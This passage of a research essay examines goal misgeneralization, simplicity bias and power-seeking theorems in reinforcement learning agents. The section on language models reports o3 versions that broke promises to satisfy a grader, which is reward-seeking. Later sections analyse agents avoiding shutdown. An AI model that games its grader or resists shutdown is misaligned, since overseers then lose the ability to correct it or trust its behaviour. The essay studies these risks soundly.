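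The explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. A green line isn't bright in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red goes to the gem. For an agent that relies on green, both objects are bright, and the green line looks the same as the line from training.

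To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a green line is invisible in the red grid. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Some agents did not fit the pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the line's shape.

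Simplicity is unlikely to explain the split between red and green. Swapping the two grids changes only the colours of the walls and the mouse, so a function of one grid is as simple as a function of the other. Training seems to have settled on one by chance.

Some preferences are also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is bright in all three grids, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one trained agent, or even a few, can therefore mislead researchers about which preferences training usually produces.

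### Preferences after one or two rounds of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goals instead of the seeds. Their agents learned to reach an object in 8 by 8 mazes from images of 128 by 128 pixels. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 started as copies of these and trained on a second object, which was always red or black. Each round of training lasted 3 million steps of PPO.

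At test time, every agent faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that was new to it, for 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young summarized the choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object $A$ gets a score $v_A$, and the model assumes

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, though training did not require them to be.

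Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature shows how much that feature attracts an agent. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. Black is zero in all three colour grids, which probably makes it a weak signal. A colour is also a poor guide to the goal if it appears elsewhere in the maze, such as on the walls.

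The first goal still influenced agents after they had trained on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training made that feature more attractive, and the new goal's other feature became less attractive than it would have been otherwise. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model that has 10 adjustable numbers per agent, whereas the agents' networks have 4.8 million weights. In the model, an object with features $\phi$ has value $\phi\cdot Sw$, where $w$ holds the adjustable numbers and the matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns each feature. Training on a goal $\phi_g$ moves $w$ in the direction $S^{T}\phi_g$ until the goal's value reaches a fixed level.

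For example, suppose this level is 5, shapes have an entry of 2 in $S$, colours have an entry of 1, and all other entries are zero. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The red ring is already worth 1 when the second round starts, so the ring shape gains less value and ends at 3.2 instead of 4. The cross keeps its value, so this agent would still choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69 percent of the time, even though it trained on the ring last.

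When $S$ was fitted to agents trained on one goal, the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The study used one algorithm, one type of network and one seed per agent. The seed matters less for averages over many agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to interpret any single agent's preferences cautiously.

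### Measuring simplicity before the test

To test whether simplicity bias determines the choice, researchers have to measure the simplicity of both options without using the choice, and then predict the result. If "simple" means whichever feature won, then colour was simple in 2022 and shape was simple in 2026, and the explanation fits every possible result without explaining why one feature won. Langosco and colleagues' prediction has the same weakness where it includes features "favored by the inductive biases" of the model, because one can say that of any feature an agent picks.

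Intuition is an unreliable guide to which goal is simpler, even in CoinRun. "Go right" sounds simpler than "go to the coin" because it ignores the coin's position, but for a linear policy the answer depends on how the policy receives that position. Suppose the policy receives the agent's position $x$ and the coin's position $c$, both between −1 and 1, and goes right if $w_1x + w_2c + b > 0$. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and the coin is at the right end, about 30 percent of such networks reach it from every position. When the coin is moved to the left end, 36 percent of those successful networks still go right from every position, and another 36 percent go to the coin from every position. If the coin's position is instead given on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1, these shares become 91 percent and less than 1 percent.

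Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) do measure complexity separately in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. It describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings around a solution shrinks as the score required to count as good approaches the solution's own. A low $\lambda$ means many nearby settings work almost equally well. Regret, $G$, is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the policy's expected reward.

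They analyse an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over weights and updates it after each episode. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

$$F = nG + \lambda \log n.$$

A simple policy with higher regret can therefore win at first. A more complex policy with lower regret takes over at about the $n$ for which

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } G}.$$

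If $\lambda$ differs by 10 and regret by 0.1, the switch comes after about 650 episodes. If regret differs by 0.01, it takes about 9,100. If two goals earn the same reward in training, their regret is equal, so the simpler policy remains favored however long training lasts. This would explain why agents keep a proxy that never fails in training, and why a small share of levels where it does fail can be enough to make them abandon it.

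The agent looked for cheese in an 11-by-11 maze without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top left by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated $\lambda$ rose. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly because the environment had only 14,520 states.

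This is good evidence that an agent can learn a simple proxy before the intended goal, with "simple" defined in advance. The link to ordinary training is weaker, because nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like the idealized learner. The measure also depends on the weights and not just the behaviour, since in the final stage the estimated $\lambda$ gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed.

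The four studies meet the standard to different degrees:

| Study | What the agents favoured | Measured separately from the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Location over object; colour over shape; keys over chests | Nothing |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Whichever colour grid the agent relied on | Reliance on red or green, from a different pair of objects |
| Brown and Young | Shape over colour, and features of earlier goals | How quickly agents learn each feature, estimated from other agents' choices |
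| Elliott and colleagues | The corner first, then the cheese | Complexity of the policy |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Brown and Young, make predictions that could have failed, so their explanations aren't circular. But they predict agents' choices from other choices, and neither study shows that the favoured feature is simpler. Only Elliott and colleagues measure simplicity, in an environment where the reward eventually separates the goals.

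A direct test would combine these methods. Researchers could train separate networks to recognize each feature from labelled images, count the updates each one needs, and use the counts to predict which feature an agent will follow when both earn the same reward. They would then test the prediction by training many agents with different seeds. If making the slower feature easier to recognize also reversed the agents' preference, that would be strong evidence that ease of learning causes the preference.

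It may be easier to remove the ambiguity than to predict how an agent will resolve it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the wrong goals as shortcut reward functions and selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on levels where the proxy and the goal require different behavior, so it trains more on those levels. Selecting levels by low reward alone is less reliable, because some levels give little reward to any agent.

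### Language models and their graders

Training language models by reinforcement learning creates a similar ambiguity. A program called a grader scores the models' answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the strategies "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" get the same score. Researchers call the second strategy reward-seeking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. They then test both copies on a task that can be finished only by breaking a promise. The more the copies differ, the more the model's behaviour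 depends on its beliefs about the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

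The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it by comparing public versions of the model Olmo 3 from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

In the o3 experiment, training changed which strategy the model followed, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either strategy. They expect more training to increase reward-seeking because the strategy scores well in many environments and because models are becoming more aware of their situation. Neither reason requires a preference for simple functions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* does appeal to simplicity, calling reward-seeking "a simple goal that doesn't require any unnecessary instrumental reasoning". This claim is about how simple the goal is to describe in words, which may not match how easily a network learns it.

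*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general theory. It describes quantitatively how training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests this description on several training pipelines and models.

Selection of this kind can work without any simplicity bias. Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 percent, however simple or complex the trait is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this kind of rise in a policy stored as a table, which has no network and so no spectral bias. With the same reward function in every run, traits became more common when they happened to accompany high-quality actions and rarer when they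 accompanied poor ones.

Simplicity could still affect how likely a goal is before selection begins. The forum post *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking begins with some prior probability, and more diverse training can offset a lower prior. The boundary between reward-seeking emerging and not emerging is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A network's bias towards simple functions might help set the prior, but diverse enough training could outweigh that bias.

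The effect of variety could also be a simplicity effect, if simplicity means a short description length. Suppose a separate habit for each environment takes 20 bits to specify, and a general rule for working out what the grader rewards takes 200. The habits take fewer bits in total when there are fewer than ten environments, and the general rule takes fewer when there are more than ten. Marty and colleagues' account uses the same logic, in which more data justify a longer rule. The hypothesis that diverse training favours reward-seeking is therefore compatible with a simplicity bias. Confirming it would not show that such a bias exists, however, because training would favour a strategy that earns more reward across environments even without one.

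## Formal arguments on whether the biases favour keeping options open

Whatever goal an agent learns in training, it can usually pursue that goal better if nobody shuts it down. Two theorems make this idea precise by counting reward functions. The first is about optimal policies, so it does not depend on the biases of networks. The second extends to trained policies, but only under a condition that a bias towards simple functions can violate.

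### Counting rewards at a fork

Suppose the player in Pac-Man is at a fork. Going left ends in death by a ghost, while going right leads to a later choice between ending with a cherry and ending with an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and going right is best in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli use this example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to explain a general theorem that Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). In that theorem, the orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. "Most" reward functions favour option B over option A if every orbit has at least as many members that favour B as favour A.

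Their main result concerns agents that maximize average reward per step over unlimited time, and it treats shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could stay in other states for good, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that this tendency grows with the number of alternatives. If the agent has $n$ times as many other places to stay, at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit favour those places. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

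Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best possible value of state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

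Moving to a state with more power is not always optimal. In one environment, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions, while moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest.

Having more choices is not enough for the theorem either. Suppose going left leads to outcome 1 for certain, while going right offers a choice between two gambles. One gives a 70 percent chance of outcome 2 and a 30 percent chance of outcome 3, and the other reverses these chances. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, going left is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes, although it offers fewer choices. The theorem therefore requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.

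### From optimal to trained policies

Turner and Tadepalli found that the result hardly depends on the agent being optimal. An agent that always picks the worst ending also avoids death in four of the six orders. An agent that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 is more likely to survive than die in two orders and equally likely to do either in the other four. In each case, rearranging the rewards can change which ending the agent reaches.

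They call this property retargetability. Let $f(X \mid u)$ be the probability that training on the rewards $u$ produces a policy that ends in the set of outcomes $X$. Training is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ that reverses every preference for $A$. That is, whenever $f(A \mid u) > f(B \mid u)$, the rearranged rewards $\phi\cdot u$ give $f(B \mid \phi\cdot u) > f(A \mid \phi\cdot u)$. If $n$ rearrangements do this and never produce the same rewards twice, then in every orbit

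$$\#\{u' : f(B \mid u') > f(A \mid u')\} \;\geq\; n\;\#\{u' : f(A \mid u') > f(B \mid u')\}.$$

The proof is a matching argument. Each reward function that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two reward functions share a partner.

The theorem counts reward functions, so it can hold even if the agent usually ends up in $A$. Suppose an agent survives with probability 0.51 in the four orders that favour survival and always dies in the other two. The agent "tends" to survive in the theorem's sense, but dies 66 percent of the time on average over the six orders.

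A stricter condition on training rules this out:

$$f(A \mid u) \;\leq\; f(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot u).$$

For example, if we swap the rewards for death and the cherry, training must lead to the cherry at least as often as it led to death before the swap. If this holds for every reward function under consideration, and $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, the factor of $n$ follows.

A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each option can satisfy the condition. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a simple learner with five actions is retargetable from any one action to the other four. If it explores 10 percent of the time, then by their formula it has at least a 92 percent chance of finding the best action within 100 trials, whichever action that is. In a network, however, an update for one state also affects other states. Rearranging the rewards doesn't change how updates spread, so the policy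 that leads to the cherry may be much harder to learn than the one that led to death.

### Two decisions with one shared rule

In a small example, an agent chooses Left or Right in each of two states. In the first state, Left ends in outcome 1 and Right leads to the second state, where Left ends in outcome 2 and Right in outcome 3. The agent receives an undiscounted reward only at the end. A tabular learner finds the best policy. A learner that can represent only the simplest policies, which take the same action in both states, can reach outcome 1 or outcome 3 but never outcome 2.

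| Rewards for outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Table learner ends in | One-action learner ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 3 | 3 |

The table learner avoids any given outcome in four of the six orders. The one-action learner avoids shutdown in three of the six if shutdown is outcome 1, and in all six if shutdown is outcome 2.

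The stricter condition fails when we swap outcomes 1 and 2. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the one-action learner always ends in outcome 1. The condition requires it to always end in outcome 2 after the swap, but it never does. Swapping outcomes 1 and 3 still satisfies the condition, so the theorem applies with $n = 1$ instead of $n = 2$ and guarantees only that the learner avoids outcome 1 in at least half of the orders.

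The gap widens with more decisions. Suppose nine states form a row, where Left ends the episode with a different outcome in each state, Right continues, and the last Right leads to a tenth outcome. If the ten outcomes have distinct rewards in random order, the table learner avoids the first outcome 90 percent of the time. The one-action learner avoids it only half the time, because it can reach just the first and tenth outcomes.

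A learner can also avoid shutdown without keeping its options open. In the original example, going Right at the start keeps options open, and the one-action learner does this in three of the six orders, whichever outcome is shutdown. When shutdown is outcome 2, this learner always avoids it but gives up its options in the other three orders.

The bias can also increase option-preserving behaviour. Suppose the agent begins in a hallway before the start, where Right leads to the start and Left keeps it in the hallway with no reward. If all three outcomes have positive rewards, the one-action learner always goes right. It therefore keeps its options open at the start in all six possible orders of the rewards, compared with four for the table learner. With the hallway, the agent can continue past the start by repeating the same action, but has to switch actions to stop at outcome 1. Whether simplicity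 favours keeping options open therefore depends on which actions the agent can repeat and which situations it has to distinguish.

### The same effect in a network during training

Early in training, spectral bias can make a practical network behave as if it were limited to one action. Suppose the network learns how much better Right is than Left in each of the two states. Its targets are exact, it trains equally on both states, and all its estimates start at zero. The neural tangent kernel is 1 between each state and itself and $\rho$ between the two states.

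With rewards of 5, 10 and 0, Right is better by 5 at the start and worse by 10 in the second state. The first training step changes the estimate for the start in proportion to

$$5 - 10\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is greater than 0.5, this is negative. The large error in the second state outweighs the smaller error in the start state, so the network initially ranks Left higher in both states. It ends in outcome 1, although outcome 2 has twice the reward.

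Training corrects the difference between the states more slowly than their average, so with $\rho = 0.8$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the network needs about 195 updates before it chooses correctly. Until then, it reaches the same outcomes as the one-action learner in all six orders, and afterwards it matches the table learner. With $\rho = 0.98$, it needs about 2,000 updates.

In this example, the bias only slows the agent in learning the best policy. It would matter more for an agent that stops training early, or whose training data depend on its policy. An agent that goes left at the start never sees the second state, so it might never collect the data it needs to correct its mistake.

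Turner and colleagues also define power for limited learners, replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, one route offers two outcomes that are easy to find. The other offers three, but two of those require exact actions that the agent is extremely unlikely to discover. The second route has more power by the original definition, although the first is more useful to this agent. The one-action learner is similarly limited. Once it has gone right at the start, it can only go right again, so the second state offers it no more choice than a dead end.

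### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. For most reward functions, an agent that could reach any possible final screen and always reached the one with the highest reward would therefore leave the room.

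They also consider rewards that depend only on the items the agent holds at the end, with one weight for each of the four kinds of item. The only item in the first room is a key. Swapping the key's weight with that of any of the other three kinds can give an ideal agent a reason to leave the room, so at least three times as many rearrangements of the weights favour leaving as favour staying.

The result is different for DQN. In earlier experiments, a basic DQN agent scored zero in this game, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never gets the first key. Without a key, it can't open a door and reach the other items. Its experience is the same whatever the four weights are, so no choice of weights can train it to leave. This is a failure of exploration, and it would occur even if the network could fit every value function perfectly.

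They next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two weights makes it leave. This step is flawed because they also say the agent could finish with both items. With positive weights, both items are always worth more than the key alone, so a good optimizer would leave in either case. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that records promising places and returns to them, to be even more retargetable because it can explore the whole level.

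A constant reward is a special case because rearranging it changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli expect the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some policies more readily than others, to keep the agent in the first room. This is their most direct statement about the effect of such a bias, and in this case the bias leads to few outcomes. They did not train agents to test this prediction. An agent that stays in the first room has failed to use its options, but it can still leave later if it is alive, whereas Pac-Man loses his options permanently by dying.

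### Stronger algorithms

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms are often impressive because they are retargetable, meaning they can direct an agent towards many different outcomes. If so, better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would train agents that seek power for most reward functions. In 2022 they wrote that agents were not dangerous because they could not learn complex action sequences, such as those needed to resist shutdown.

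The example with two decisions supports the first part of this claim. With enough updates, the network reaches every outcome when that outcome has the highest reward. But the effect on shutdown depends on where shutdown is:

| Stage of training, with $\rho = 0.8$ | Orders in which the agent avoids outcome 1 | Orders in which it avoids outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First 195 updates or so | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
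| Afterwards | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

If shutdown is outcome 2, the better-trained agent shuts down more often, because it has learned to do so when shutdown has the highest reward. It still avoids shutdown under most orderings of the rewards. More retargetable training therefore moves an agent towards the frequency that counting predicts, whether that is higher or lower than its previous frequency.

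An algorithm can also perform well on some rewards without being retargetable across a whole orbit. Suppose a ring of 20 states has rewards that are all different and vary smoothly around the ring. The rewards can be arranged in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, but only 40 of these, the rotations and reflections of the original, keep the same rewards next to each other. Almost all the others jump sharply between neighbouring states. A network with a strong preference for slowly varying functions might do very well on the 40 and learn slowly on most of the rest.

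Turner and Tadepalli note that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical reward function over screens would look like random noise to a person, while rewards based on items train competent policies more easily because they are regular. Practical training may therefore be unable to produce competent policies for most reward functions in an orbit. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent will behave under those reward functions unless the training process still satisfies its condition. The networks that improved benchmark scores through a stronger simplicity bias were trained only on natural tasks, so their success is weak evidence of retargetability in this broad sense.

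### Rewards that people would write

People tend to write rewards that vary smoothly or depend on a few features, and rearranging such a reward usually produces one that nobody would write, so their choices aren't random draws from an orbit. When a commenter raised this online, Turner agreed it was a limitation of the results. The commenter thought the basic argument would still hold for most natural reward functions, but wasn't sure how far it would generalize.

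Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They compare an orbit to a vote in which every member counts equally, and note that designers are more likely to specify some members than others. They also argue that designers may find it hard to specify the members that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting orbit members can't establish it, because it is a claim about people's ability to specify rewards.

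The later theorem partly answers the objection because it needs only a family of reward functions that still contains the rearranged versions, not every possible reward function. The four item weights in *Montezuma's Revenge* form such a family, since a designer could plausibly value a sword as much as a key. Reward functions that equal 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere form another. On the ring of 20 states, this family has 20 members, all equally simple to describe, but some may still be easier for a network to realize than others.

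Another response is to weight reward functions by their simplicity. A **simplicity prior** gives a reward function a probability that halves with each extra bit in its shortest description. Suppose a short program of $c$ bits can swap the rewards of two sets of outcomes, turning any reward function that favours giving up options into one that favours keeping them. The new description is at most $c$ bits longer than the old one, so

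$$P(\text{keeping options}) \;\geq\; 2^{-c}\,P(\text{giving them up}).$$

This shows that not every reasonably simple reward function is safe. But the bound is weak. With $c = 10$, and ignoring ties, it guarantees only that reward functions that favour keeping options open have at least about 0.1 percent of the probability. Their true share could be far higher, because many different swaps would work and some of these functions are simple in their own right.

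A simplicity prior over rewards also differs from a network's bias, which applies to policies and value functions. "Reward outcome 1" and "reward outcome 2" have descriptions of almost the same length, yet the one-action learner can achieve only the first outcome. In the doubling problem, a simple reward led to an optimal policy with exponentially many pieces. Predicting the result of training would require the probability of each policy given the reward and the network, which a prior over rewards doesn't provide.

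### What counting can establish

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a related counting argument, which holds that trained models are likely to be schemers because so many different goals would lead to scheming. A schemer behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. They replied that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed.

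In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half of the inputs, but only one of them is also correct on all the other inputs. Choosing one of these functions uniformly at random would be no better than guessing on those inputs, but the trained networks did much better when the target was simple.

This criticism applies to anyone who assumes, without checking, that training meets the condition in the retargetability theorem, or who treats a share of an orbit as the probability that a real agent will seek power. Simplicity bias is one of the main reasons neither assumption is safe. The criticism doesn't refute the theorem, which counts reward functions and states a condition that training has to meet. It also doesn't show that trained agents will give up their options, because simplicity bias can favour policies that keep options open or policies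 that close them off.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about existential risk from AI. Thorstad describes the underlying idea as the claim that many kinds of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals and will therefore pursue it. The one-action learner shows how the inference from finding power useful to pursuing it can fail. With rewards of 5, 10 and 0, the learner would benefit from going right and keeping its options open, but it goes left because it can't represent the policy that would use those options.

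Turner's views have also changed. The 2022 paper notes that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals only loosely. Reward changes a network's weights during training, but the network doesn't necessarily pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a red herring for AI alignment, but still sees value in the retargetability result.

Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, arguing that there was insufficient evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk unless someone prompted them towards large-scale tasks. Turner still counted the deliberate creation of agents, the automation of economic decisions, misuse by states and the centralization of power as serious concerns. These later doubts are mostly about whether the theorems describe real training, and they do not dispute the mathematics.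 They also make a network's biases more important, because if an agent doesn't simply maximize its reward, its behaviour in new situations must depend partly on how it generalizes.

### An experiment to test the condition

No published experiment seems to have trained networks on rearranged rewards and recorded how often they shut down or lose options. Studies of random networks and benchmark difficulty have varied the reward in a fixed environment, but they measured scores and learning speed. The experiments with two goals tested what agents do when both goals earned the same reward in training. Neither kind of study compares $f(A \mid u)$ with $f(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot u)$.

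The example with two decisions would be a good place to start. Researchers could train a table learner and several networks on all six orders of the rewards, with 100 random seeds for each order. With 600 runs per learner, they could estimate how often each one avoids a given outcome, with an error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the predicted 17-point difference between avoiding the outcome in three of the six orders and avoiding it in four. The same runs would cover every possible position of shutdown, because calling an outcome "shutdown" doesn't affect training.

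The experiment would have to separate simplicity bias from poor exploration. One group of agents could learn from a fixed dataset that contains every transition, and another could collect its own data. Researchers could make the observations of the two states more or less similar, measure the kernel between them before training, and predict which orders the network will get wrong. They could also add Fourier features, which should weaken the connection between the states if the features' frequencies are high enough. If networks with a larger $\rho$ took longer to match the table learner even with complete data, this would be good evidence that the bias causes the difference.

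A constant reward would show which outcomes each network reaches without guidance and test Turner and Tadepalli's prediction about inductive bias. Researchers should also record the score relative to the best possible, since an agent that fails to optimize its reward function may avoid shutdown for a different reason from one that succeeds.

The next step would be for researchers to put an agent in a maze with many exits, one of which shuts it down, and count the exits it can still reach after each step. They would place the shutdown exit on a simple route, such as straight ahead, in some runs and on a route with several turns in others. Simplicity bias should make shutdown more common than counting predicts in the first case and less common in the second. If the position made no difference, the bias would probably matter less in practice than these examples suggest.
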